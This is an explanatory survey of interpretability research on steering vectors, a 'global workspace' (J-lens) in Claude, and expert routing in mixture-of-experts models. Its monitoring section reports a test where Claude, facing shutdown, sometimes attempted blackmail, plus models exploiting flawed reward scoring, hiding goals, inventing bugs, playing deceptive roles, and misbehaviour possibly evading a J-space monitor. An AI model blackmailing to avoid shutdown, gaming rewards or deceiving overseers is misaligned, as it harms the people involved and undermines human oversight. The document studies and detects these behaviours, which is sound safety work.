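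Vectors don't strictly need to point in similar directions to transfer, either. In Emu3.5, the text and image vectors for most concepts were nearly perpendicular, but many still transferred. The separation between image and text activations can itself affect behaviour. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) took the average difference between them in Chameleon-30B and used it to steer the model on problems without images. Accuracy fell by 33.6 percentage points on a spatial task but by only 0.4 points on a logic task. The effect was similar when the direction came from pictures of random pixels, so it didn't depend on what the images showed.

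## A shared workspace inside Claude

Steering vectors that work on both pictures and sentences suggest that several parts of a network can share one format. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a more general case in Claude, the family of language models that their employer, Anthropic, develops. They found a set of directions in the residual stream, one for each token in Claude's vocabulary, that unusually many parts of the network read from and write to. Only a small part of an activation lies along these directions, but changing that part altered Claude's answers much more than changing the rest. Most of the experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some also cover the smaller Haiku 4.5 or the larger Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

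The idea of a workspace comes from a theory of human consciousness that Bernard Baars published in 1988. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, summarise it in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). According to the theory, the brain contains specialised processors, such as those for vision and movement, that work in parallel and largely in isolation. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to all of them, so a person can talk about it, hold it in mind or reason with it. The workspace holds little at a time, and routine processing, such as keeping one's balance, doesn't need it. Some researchers build a workspace into a network's design, but nobody designed the one in Claude. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience.

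### Reading activations as words

People can usually describe what they are conscious of, so Gurnee and colleagues looked for activations that make Claude more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. Suppose an experimenter slightly changes the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final residual stream at that position and at every later position $t'$. A matrix of derivatives, called the Jacobian, gives the size of each shift per unit of change. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, averages this matrix over positions and over 1,000 texts:

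$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \geq t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

To read an activation $h$, the experimenter multiplies it by this matrix and then applies the model's usual output step:

$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h)\big)$$

The matrix $W_U$ gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities, producing a ranked list of words. Averaging over texts is essential because the Jacobian for a single text also reflects how that text uses a concept, while the average keeps the general tendency to say the word.

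An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and treats every layer as if it used the same coordinates as the last one. It works fairly well in late layers but gives mostly noise in earlier ones. Another method, the tuned lens, trains a map from each layer to predict the model's output, and it tends to show the answer instead of the steps that lead to it. On a prompt that required Claude to identify Mars and then its colour, the J-lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" at successive depths, while the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards. (Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100 by depth.)

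Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is the J-lens direction for one token. As *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains, a small push along this direction raises the token's score more, on average, than an equal push in any other direction. There are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, so a combination of enough J-lens directions could produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that a few of these directions, usually 25 or fewer, can produce with positive weights. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest such combination. In Claude, this part accounts for at most 10% of the variance.

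### Swapping one concept for another

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude has to identify a spider and then recall how many legs it has. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens shows it in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues replaced it with "ant" using a coordinate swap. The swap finds the amounts $c_s$ and $c_a$ of the "spider" direction $v_s$ and the "ant" direction $v_a$ that together best match the activation, and then exchanges them:

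$$\tilde h = h + \alpha\,(c_s - c_a)(v_a - v_s)$$

The normal strength is $\alpha$ = 1. As a made-up example, let $v_s$ = (1, 0, 0), $v_a$ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and $h$ = (2.3, 0.4, 5). This activation contains 2 units of "spider", 0.5 units of "ant" and an unrelated signal of 5. The swap changes it to (1.7, 1.6, 5), which contains 0.5 units of "spider", 2 units of "ant" and the same unrelated signal.

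The amounts of "spider" and "ant" have to be computed together because their directions overlap. Comparing $h$ with $v_a$ alone would give 1.7, which greatly overstates the amount of "ant". A double-strength swap ($\alpha$ = 2) gives (1.1, 2.8, 5), which contains −1 unit of "spider" and 3.5 of "ant", both outside the range of the original amounts.

When Gurnee and colleagues applied the swap at every token position, Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. As with request-patching, the later layers combined the new message with knowledge it lacked. But the swap needs only the names of the two concepts, with no donor prompt.

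Another swap changed a rhyme that Claude had planned but not yet written. Claude had completed a rhyming couplet with "the coming fight", and the J-lens already showed "fight" at the start of the line. After the swap replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the planned rhyme also influenced the word before it.

Across 50 questions that need an unstated intermediate step, the swap made the expected new answer the most likely one in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers. This is evidence against the possibility that the "ant" direction already contains some of the direction for "6", because then both swaps should start to work at the same depth.

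Neel Nanda finds this convincing in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026). Nanda leads research at Google DeepMind on how language models work internally, and wrote the review at Anthropic's invitation. However, on some prompts in Nanda's replication with the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the intermediate concept and swapping the answer were about equally effective.

### A small part with most of the effect

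A successful swap doesn't show that the J-space is a better place to intervene than the rest of the activation. To compare the two, Gurnee and colleagues recorded Claude's activation just before it responded to "Tell me about" a concept, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split the resulting vector into a J-space part, made from 16 J-lens directions, and a remainder. The J-space part held only 6 to 7% of the variance.

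They then asked Claude to choose an item from a category, such as a sport, and tried to change the choice by swapping along one part or the other. They rescaled all the changes to the same size. A similar experiment used questions with an unstated intermediate step. Its concept vectors came from prompts that implied the same concept in different ways, and the J-space part typically held 10 to 15% of the variance.

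| Signal swapped | New item among the five likeliest answers | New answer to a two-step question ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The first test favours the J-space by construction, because J-lens directions are the ones that best raise the probability of a word, and the test measures whether Claude says that word. The two-step questions are a fairer test because nobody chose the "spider" direction for its effect on Claude's answer about the number of legs.

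For the last row of the table, the researchers changed the remainder but kept the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values in all later layers. This cut the success rate on two-step questions from 28% to 6%. So changes outside the J-space worked mostly because later layers wrote the new concept into the J-space.

### One message with many receivers

The interface argument predicts that a message keeps its meaning for different receivers. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with prompts about the capital, language and continent of France. They replaced "France" with "China" in the same way each time, and Claude answered "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia".

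A larger test included four questions each about countries, months, animals and numbers. The swap made the expected answer the most likely one in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. At normal strength, it succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of the 48 with numbers. Months fell in between, and swaps of animals rarely worked.

The swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. Claude may do simple arithmetic outside the J-space, or it may represent small numbers along directions that don't match their tokens. An experimenter can better predict whether a swap will succeed by first checking how strongly the original concept is present.

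The network's weights also suggest that many components receive these signals. In the workspace layers, an MLP amplifies a signal along a J-lens direction up to about ten times as strongly as one along a random direction. Signals along the output directions of individual neurons do not receive this extra amplification. The measurement tests each direction alone, so the effect may differ within a full activation.

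Gurnee and colleagues also matched each MLP neuron with the most similar direction in a pool made up half of J-lens directions and half of directions from neurons in neighbouring layers. In the workspace layers, a J-lens direction was the best match for 60 to 65% of neurons, compared with about 15% in earlier layers. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that J-space patterns and ordinary ones differ in their connections by a factor of about 100 in some parts of the network.

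Gurnee and colleagues then identified the 1% of attention heads in the workspace layers that best preserve and amplify J-lens directions. They tested these heads by telling Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, then adding the direction for a concept while Claude read the message. Claude named the concept in 54% of trials, but in only 9% after the researchers disabled those heads. Disabling random heads in the same layers did not reduce the rate. On ordinary text, disabling the selected heads changed Claude's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

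An edit is also less selective when many receivers read it, as with the accountant who reads the Artist's order. For example, the France-to-China swap can't change the capital Claude gives without also changing the language it names.

### Where the workspace starts and how much it holds

The J-lens gives meaningful results only from about layer 38. After about layer 92, it mostly shows the next word Claude will produce. The lens could be failing in the early layers, so Gurnee and colleagues looked for the same boundary without using it. In sentences such as one about a sister who wants to visit a country, they replaced the country's input vector with a blend of the vectors for two countries. In early layers, the activation varied roughly in proportion to the blend. From around layer 38, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them as the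 blend changed.

This resembles what Dehaene and Naccache call ignition. In the brain, a stimulus just strong enough to become conscious triggers either a widespread, lasting response or a brief, local one. Their first draft, written before the blending experiment, listed the lack of evidence for ignition as a major difference between Claude and the brain. They still consider it unclear whether the J-space has the same capacity limits as the human workspace.

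About 25 J-lens directions are typically active at once, but they don't represent 25 separate ideas. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were present at any point across all the workspace layers, with one or two in a single layer. When the words were all animals, nearly all 80 on the list appeared after Claude had read the first few, so the directions were evidently representing the category together. Swapping one of them may therefore leave much of the original message in place.

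Different tasks can also compete for the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to copy a sentence while silently solving an arithmetic problem. The answer appeared prominently in the J-space in 95% of trials, but in only 72% when Claude also had to keep an unrelated concept in mind.

The effect of an intervention also depends on the layer. In one experiment, a sentence about croissants and the Louvre implied France, and Claude had to name a different country. Removing the "France" direction from the early workspace layers made Claude about five times as likely to name France by mistake, but didn't impair its ability to name France when asked to. Removing the direction from the late layers made "France" less likely in both tasks.

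### What bypasses the workspace

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in a particular language and swapped that language for another in the J-space. These are the results for a Spanish passage after a swap from Spanish to French:

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
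| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts the passage | Yes | Yes |

The pattern held across eight passages. The J-lens showed the name of the language about equally often in all the tasks, including those where the swap had no effect.

Claude can continue a text with lines of the right width, which requires tracking the number of characters. The J-lens showed no numbers during this task, and swapping numbers had no effect on where Claude broke the line. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, the number appeared in the J-lens, and a swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. Claude therefore has at least two ways to use the count, and an experimenter who edits the J-space controls only one of them.

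To find out what else depends on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token position. They spared the directions for words Claude was about to produce, so that the removal would not just stop it from saying the answer. They tested three versions that covered different ranges of layers. The heaviest version reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

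The same intervention hardly affected Sonnet 4.5's performance at answering multiple-choice questions, classifying sentiment, judging grammar or finding answers in a given text. But the model fell well below an intact Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating, completing analogies, decoding simple ciphers and writing sonnets. It also did much worse on trivia questions that required it to produce the answer itself. Its descriptions of experience became flatter and more mechanical, whether they were about Claude or an imagined person.

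The intervention affected Claude's performance on mathematical word problems much less when Claude wrote out its working than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written text carries intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise hold. If so, text can partly replace the J-space as a channel.

### Monitoring what a model leaves unsaid

Because the J-lens produces words, people can read its output without training a separate probe for each concept. Gurnee and colleagues used it on a test in which Claude, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Before Claude wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional".

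The researchers then removed the directions for 28 tokens associated with artificial scenarios. The share of runs in which Claude called the situation a test in its written reasoning fell from 71% to 3%. Claude attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none of 180 before. The J-space signal therefore seems to have contributed to Claude's good behaviour, although Claude still didn't attempt blackmail in most runs without it.

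Nanda points out that the intervention may mainly have stopped Claude from writing words like "test", which would itself affect what Claude wrote next. Nanda still expects some effect on the decision, because Claude had not attempted blackmail even in the original runs where it never mentioned a test. Removing an equal number of unrelated words in another experiment would help show how specific the effect is.

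Other examples involved information missing from Claude's output. Opus 4.5 ignored a set of fabricated search results without explaining why. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" at those results. Nanda had not thought of this explanation when reading the transcript. Nanda considers the lens most useful for suggesting such hypotheses and is less confident that it can confirm them.

The lens also detected a hidden goal in a model that researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this from users. The J-lens showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of ordinary responses, while the logit lens showed neither. The words never appeared in a version without the hidden goal. But Nanda cautions that this kind of training may keep a narrow topic unusually active, so a real hidden goal could be harder to find.

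Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) give fuller descriptions than the J-lens, because their text can express relationships between concepts, while the J-lens gives only a list of words. One model translates an activation into text, and another is trained alongside it to reconstruct the activation from that text, so the text has to preserve as much information as possible. However, the first model may invent details that the second has learned to use as a code, and NLAs need much more compute than the J-lens.

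Gurnee and colleagues compared the two methods as tools for an automated auditor, an AI agent that investigates transcripts. The auditor assessed 18 claims about what happened inside Claude in six cases. The methods did about equally well in four of them. In a case where Claude had exploited a flawed scoring rule, the auditor scored 4.5 out of 10 with the J-lens and 10 with the NLA. In another, where Claude unexpectedly answered in Russian, it scored 6.0 with the J-lens and 9.9 with the NLA. The comparison favours NLAs because the answers treated as correct came from earlier NLA results.

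A commenter on Nanda's review tested whether the J-lens could detect when Qwen2.5-7B followed a hint without saying so. The J-lens scored 0.746 on new data, compared with 0.690 for a method based only on word frequencies, but the difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance. Overhead is less of an obstacle, since *Anthropic's J-Lens a research engineer's analysis* found that monitoring a small set of words adds almost none to text generation.

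A monitor that reads only the J-space could still miss harmful behaviour. Claude can continue a Spanish passage without using the J-space, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that misbehaviour might bypass it too if it is practised enough. Viswanath found a related gap in Llama-70B by injecting only the part of a concept that lies outside the J-space. The model denied noticing anything, but the injection still had effects.

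### Training the contents

Removing or swapping a concept changes only a single run. Gurnee and colleagues also tried to change what Claude normally puts into the J-space, using a method they call counterfactual reflection training. The idea is that if Claude reasons with concepts it could put into words, training it to say something when asked should also affect its reasoning when nobody asks.

The researchers collected unfinished transcripts of Haiku 4.5 working on tasks and added a question asking it to reflect, for example on the most honest thing to do. Haiku wrote each reflection using 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave. They then trained the model to produce the reflections without the principles. They trained it only on the reflections, not on what it did in the tasks.

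They tested the model without asking it to reflect. One set of tests placed it in a transcript where an agent had invented a software bug, and asked for a progress report. Another gave it a role with hidden instructions to deceive the user. The graders' scores range from 0 for honest to 1 for deceptive:

| Model | Invented bug | Deceptive role |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Original, ethics words removed from the J-space | 0.25 | 0.48 |
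| Trained | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Trained, ethics words removed from the J-space | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Removing words such as "ethical" and "honestly" cancelled almost all the improvement on the invented bugs. On the deceptive roles, removing them also made the original model worse, and the gap between the models shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25. About three quarters of the benefit on those roles therefore did not depend on the removed words.

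Nanda likes the method but considers it weak evidence for a workspace, because other theories could also have suggested it. The method is also a less direct intervention than a swap, because it changes the network's weights.

### Missing concepts and missing modules

The J-lens can only identify concepts that correspond to a single token. For "blackmail", it showed only "black". Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a second lens from Claude's average activations just before it would say a word, including words of several tokens. When they used this lens to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven, Claude said the composer of *Swan Lake* was German instead of Russian. Using the ordinary J-lens to swap the first tokens of the names did not work. But the new lens, like the tuned lens, sometimes shows the answer too early.

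A list of words also leaves out how concepts relate. The lens might show "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing what has eight legs. Nanda adds that errors in the directions probably matter more when experimenters change activations than when they read them. Removing an imperfect direction leaves some of the concept behind, and making a stronger change to compensate also adds more of the error.

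The most important gap for the interface argument is that Gurnee and colleagues found no clearly separate modules outside the J-space. They showed that many components use a common format, but not that these components form specialised parts with few other connections. Claude is therefore good evidence that a shared format has benefits, but not that those benefits come from boundaries between modules.

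Dehaene and Naccache note other differences from the brain. Their theory predicts that the brain has dedicated workspace neurons with long connections, whereas Claude's J-space uses the same units as everything else. Brain activity can also circulate and sustain itself. Information passes through Claude's layers only once per token, so Claude can continue a line of thought for longer only by drawing on earlier tokens.

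They proposed further tests based on experiments with people. In one, the last word of a sequence depends on the first, and the number of distracting words between them varies. Preliminary results from Anthropic suggest that removing the J-space makes it harder for Claude to predict the last word across longer gaps, but not when the two words are adjacent. This would be consistent with the J-space being a channel that keeps information available for later use.

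### Tests on open models

Nanda replicated the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, using only 25 texts to compute the lens. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection of responses that Anthropic invited, Nanda accepts that models store intermediate results in a space of this kind but gives no strong opinion on whether it resembles the workspace in the brain.

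Some evidence suggests that other kinds of models also have similar structure. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* reports that the J-lens directions of language and vision models approximately match after a rotation. If so, the relations between concepts are similar across the models, even though each model uses its own coordinates.

The method did not work on GPT-2. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested. Using 150 texts instead of 30 made almost no difference. The J-lens was also worse than the logit lens at predicting Claude's next token through most of the network, so its poor prediction of GPT-2's output is not surprising. But in GPT-2 it also did worse on a task where, according to the theory, it should do better. Gurnee and colleagues studied mainly large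 models and do not know whether small ones have a workspace.

The Qwen replication also had a new finding, that the lens showed Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", which are single tokens in Qwen's vocabulary, when a sentence was ambiguous. For instance, they appeared at an unexpected line break, shortly before the lens showed "poem" or "song". Subtracting the directions for these tokens made Qwen worse at identifying the kind of text it was reading. The tokens may therefore represent a process of resolving the ambiguity, although Nanda notes that subtracting them might just disrupt the model more generally.

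## Routing between experts in mixture-of-experts models

A swap in Claude's J-space changes the content of a message but not which modules receive it. Mixture-of-experts models allow the opposite intervention. In each layer, a component called a router chooses which parts of the network will process a token, and an experimenter can override that choice without changing the token's activation. Mixture-of-experts models are common. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) note in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* that the ten highest-ranked models with disclosed architectures all used this design.

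### How a router selects experts

In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through the same MLP in a given layer. A mixture-of-experts layer has many MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them, so the model can have far more parameters than it uses for any one token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model in many of the experiments below, has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token. Each of its 48 layers has 128 experts, and each token passes through 8 of them.

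The router is a matrix $W$ that turns the activation $h$ into one score per expert, $r = Wh$. The layer keeps the set $\mathcal{E}$ of the $k$ experts with the highest scores. It converts their scores into gate weights $g_j$ that add up to 1, and adds up the experts' outputs $f_j(h)$ in those proportions:

$$g_j = \frac{e^{r_j}}{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{E}} e^{r_i}}, \qquad y = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{E}} g_j f_j(h).$$

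The usual intervention adds a bias to one expert's score before the selection. Take a made-up layer with $k = 2$ and four experts, A to D, whose scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1. The bias goes to D:

| Bias | D's score | Experts selected | Gate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | A and B | 0.73 and 0.27 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | A and B | 0.73 and 0.27 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | A and D | 0.62 and 0.38 |
| 5 | 4 | A and D | 0.12 and 0.88 |

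A bias below 2 has no effect because D still ranks behind B. Above 2, D replaces B, and increasing the bias further only moves weight from A to D. The bias therefore affects both which experts are selected and how they are weighted, and a strong bias makes the layer depend almost entirely on D. D receives the same activation that B would have received, but the later layers receive a different sum, so the content of later messages also changes.

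### Experts and expert paths

Redirecting a message is informative only if the receivers do different jobs, and single experts rarely have one recognisable job. *RouterInterp* (2026) describes each expert as serving scattered, narrow topics. Ye and colleagues found clearer specialisation in expert paths, the sequence of top-scoring experts that a token visits from layer to layer. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a colon takes one path before a Python type, another when it introduces something, and a third between hours and minutes. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) likewise reports paths that mostly process punctuation, people's names, verbs of speech or expressions of time, although training did not require this division.

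Because the router is a matrix, it can detect only the part of an activation that lies along certain directions, at most 128 of them if there are 128 experts. Ye and colleagues use this to split every activation exactly into a part the router can detect and a part it can't:

$$h = h^{\text{vis}} + h^{\text{blind}}, \qquad W h^{\text{blind}} = 0.$$

Ye and colleagues' probes predicted a token's top expert from the visible part with about 99% accuracy. The probes also predicted it from the blind part with about 67% accuracy, a clear case of decodable but unused information, since the blind part cannot affect the choice. The blind part was the better predictor of the next layer's expert, with about 65% accuracy compared with 35% from the visible part. Ye and colleagues conclude that each layer's experts turn content into the routing signal for the next layer.

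Clustering tokens by each part also produces different groups. Ye and colleagues did this across the middle layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and drew ten examples from each cluster. Clusters based on the visible part contained 4.3 different tokens on average, while those based on the blind part contained 1.1, so they mostly repeated the same word. Tokens that shared an actual path included "overseas" and its Chinese equivalents.

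Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) are more sceptical about specialisation in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. A linear router must give similar scores to similar activations, so specialisation may simply reflect how the model arranges its activations. When different models answered the same maths question, their expert usage overlapped by about 60%, no more than for entirely different questions. This is evidence against a division of labour that all models share. However, an experimenter only needs consistent paths within one model, and the result doesn't rule those out.

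### Forcing tokens onto a path

Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, tested whether a path of experts through the layers influences the output or merely accompanies it. They took tokens that express a concept, recorded each token's top expert at every layer, and chose the most common one per layer as the target. Then they added a bias of 8 to the target's score while Qwen3-30B-A3B generated text. In the standard setup, this changed one of the eight experts that received each token in each of 16 middle layers, and the router still chose the other seven. For comparison, they applied the same bias to a path of randomly chosen experts.

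Athmaram and colleagues first tried to steer the model toward a format. They gave it the start of a Python type annotation and forced the colon and the following tokens onto the clock-time path in layers 8 to 39. Without steering, the model continued with a type such as "float". With steering, it wrote strings such as "040610000061". The share of digits in the output rose from 0.087 to 0.792, compared with 0.018 for the random path. They describe this as a 44-fold increase over the random path, but the random path suppressed digits, and the increase over the unsteered model is ninefold. Most of the strings are not readable times, so the output matches the target only crudely.

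The second kind of target was a topic. They built a religion path from Chinese words and used it to steer 60 neutral English prompts, such as "Let me tell you about". English religion words became 7.1 times as probable as with the random path, and words from a second list, not used to choose the target, became 12.4 times as probable. Chinese and English words share no tokens, so the path can't have worked by repeating the words used to build it. Yet the generated text hardly changed. A money path made money words 3.6 times as probable, but they appeared no more often in the text than with the random path.

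### Shifted probabilities and unchanged text

Athmaram and colleagues suggest that digits reinforce themselves. Once the model has written one, it becomes part of the context and makes another more likely, whereas a religious word may have no such effect. They tested the first half of this explanation by steering only some of 12 generated tokens:

| Tokens steered | Share of digits |
|---|---|
| None | 0.085 |
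| First only | 0.21 |
| First four | 0.60 |
| All after the fourth | 0.41 |
| All | 0.79 |

When the first four tokens were steered, the model kept writing digits after the steering stopped. If those four tokens were single digits and the other eight were normal, digits would make up at most about 39% of the text, but the measured share was 60%. The evidence from steering one token is weaker, because the same calculation gives 16%, not far below the measured 21%.

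The second half of the explanation remains a hypothesis, and there is a simpler one. The religion path raised the probability of religion words only from 0.12% to 0.83%, while the clock-time path raised the probability of clock-time tokens to as much as 46%. A word with a probability below 1% will rarely appear, whether or not it would reinforce itself. An experiment to separate the two explanations would need to steer a topic until its words were as probable as the clock-time tokens, then stop steering and see whether the topic persisted.

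Some topics were also easier to steer than others. Of nine concepts, religion and money responded strongly and law weakly, while medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time did not respond reliably. The rarity and distinctiveness of a topic's vocabulary did not explain the difference. Some paths promoted the wrong topic. The nature path lowered the log-odds of nature words and raised those of religion words by 1.67, multiplying their odds by about five. A rise in religion words therefore does not always mean that an experimenter has found the religion path, although that path raised their log-odds more, by 2.59.

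### Expert identity and gate weight

The bias of 8 raised the target expert's gate weight to about 0.96, far above the 0.42 or so of an expert that naturally ranks first. This extra weight makes the effect larger. With a bias of 6, the target already ranked first at every steered layer, but increasing the bias to 8 still raised the probability of clock-time tokens from 0.139 to 0.457.

To test whether any expert would have the same effect, Athmaram and colleagues forced either the religion expert or a random one into the selected set at a range of weights. Religion words became more probable as the religion expert's weight increased, but never rose above their normal level with the random expert. With the religion expert at a weight of 0.42, close to what the router normally gives its first choice, religion words were 3.45 times as probable as in the unmodified model, though rescaling raised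 the effective weight to 0.55. The result for the second word list at this weight was not statistically significant. At 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared. The researchers also compared the full religion path with experts matched for how often the model uses them, and with others matched for output size. Religion words were 3.7 times as probable on the religion path as with the first group, and 6.6 times as probable as with the second. The choice of expert evidently matters, but the headline results depend on giving the religion expert more weight than it would normally get.

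The effect of steering also depends on the layer. Steering the middle layers raised the probability of clock-time tokens to 0.418, compared with 0.076 for early layers and 0.088 for late ones. For religion, only two middle windows of eight layers had any effect.

Three other models responded much less:

| Model | Experts used per token | Concepts with their own path | Religion words, relative to random path |
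|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6 of 6 | 7.1× |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 6 of 6 | 1.3× |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60 | 3 of 6 | 3.2× |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 5 of 6 | 0.2× |

Athmaram and colleagues write that steering depends on whether a concept has its own path. Their results don't support this, since Qwen1.5-MoE has the fewest separate paths and the second-largest effect. OLMoE responded weakly partly because it does not rescale its gate weights to add up to 1, so the bias raised their total from about 0.4 to 0.98 and made the layer's whole output larger. When the researchers kept the total at its normal level, the clock-time path raised the share of digits from 0.043 to 0.281, although only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time. The religion path still did not raise religion words above their level in the unmodified model.

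All these experiments force a path onto a token that would not have taken it. Athmaram and colleagues also removed a target expert at one layer where Qwen3-30B-A3B had selected it naturally, and this did no more damage than removing a matched expert. Other experts may compensate, as backup attention heads do, and nobody has yet removed a whole path. The evidence so far shows that a path can cause the behaviour, but not that the model needs that path.

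### Choosing experts by contrast

An experimenter can also select experts by comparing two situations. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, wanted models to follow a supplied document instead of their own memory. They presented questions with and without the document containing the answer, and counted how often each expert was active on the question's tokens. An expert active on 30% of those tokens with the document and 10% without it would score 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. They then activated the experts with the highest scores and deactivated those with the lowest.

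To activate an expert, they set its score just above the highest score in the layer. In the made-up layer, D would get a score of 2.01 and a gate weight of 0.50, whereas a large bias would give it near-total control. This makes the results easier to attribute to the choice of experts.

Steering raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy from 81% to 97% on questions about documents with altered facts, and from 28% to 45% on documents that contradict each other, where the right response is to point out the conflict. Accuracy on ordinary reading questions stayed at 95%. The gains were smaller on other tests, and in OLMoE one score fell from 97% to 94%. Following a document can make the answer wrong. When a document stated that Google developed the iPod, the steered model answered "Google". Fayyaz and colleagues found that routing interventions can also strengthen or weaken a model's safety behaviour.

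### Borrowing English experts for other languages

Routing differs between languages mostly in the early and late layers. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, found that the middle layers send different languages to similar experts, and that models perform better in languages whose middle-layer routing is closer to that of English. They identified experts that are unusually active on English maths or medical text, then promoted them in the middle layers while the model worked in other languages. The average accuracy over those languages rose in every case:

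| Model | Maths | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.4% → 78.0% | 68.2% → 69.1% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 57.5% → 58.9% | 57.8% → 58.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 68.9% → 71.5% | 63.8% → 64.5% |

Each intervention promoted between 2 and 23 experts. Results varied widely around the averages. Maths in Swahili improved by 9.6 percentage points in gpt-oss-20b, while maths in Thai fell by 4.4 points in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Promoting experts outside the middle layers, or experts for non-English languages, lowered accuracy. Bandarkar and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each model after many other interventions had failed, so part of these small gains may come from picking the best settings.

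*Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports similar gains in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Steering towards experts associated with English raised average maths accuracy in six languages from 80.8% to 82.7%, and steering towards those associated with Chinese raised it to 81.5%. Almost two thirds of the gain from steering towards English experts came from Swahili, and accuracy in Japanese and German did not improve.

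Their ablations had much larger effects. They found the experts that the model uses mainly for one language, and blocked them while it solved maths problems in that language. The table gives averages over eight languages, with consistency measuring how well the answer stays in the right language:

| Layers with blocked experts | Accuracy | Language consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 90.9% |
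| Early | 73.1% | 92.0% |
| Middle | 83.6% | 90.6% |
| Late | 78.4% | 56.9% |

Blocking the early experts made the model misread the problems, and accuracy in Swahili fell from 54.8% to 6.8%. Blocking the late experts mixed up the output language. In French, language consistency fell from 88.0% to 3.6%, while accuracy rose slightly. Blocking one language's experts had little effect on other languages. This is the most specific effect of any routing intervention in this section, and it comes from experts that the model selects on its own. These results also fit with Athmaram and colleagues' failure to steer language in the middle layers.

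### Steering without changing the route

A conventional steering vector can disturb an MoE model in a way that its designer did not intend. Adding it to the activation also changes the router's scores, so the token may go to experts that are unsuited to it. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, therefore remove the part of the vector that the router can detect. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions the router reads, the edited activation is

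$$h' = h + (I - QQ^\top)\,u,$$

where $u$ is the original steering vector and $I$ the identity matrix. For example, if a router reads only the first two of three numbers, the vector (1, 2, 3) becomes (0, 0, 3), and every score stays the same. This is the same split into visible and blind parts that Ye and colleagues use.

The guarantee covers only the edited layer, because later layers can transform the change into one that affects their own routers. Zhang and colleagues therefore first run the model without steering and record the activations entering selected later routers. In the steered run, they reset the part of those activations that affects routing to its recorded value and keep the rest of the edit.

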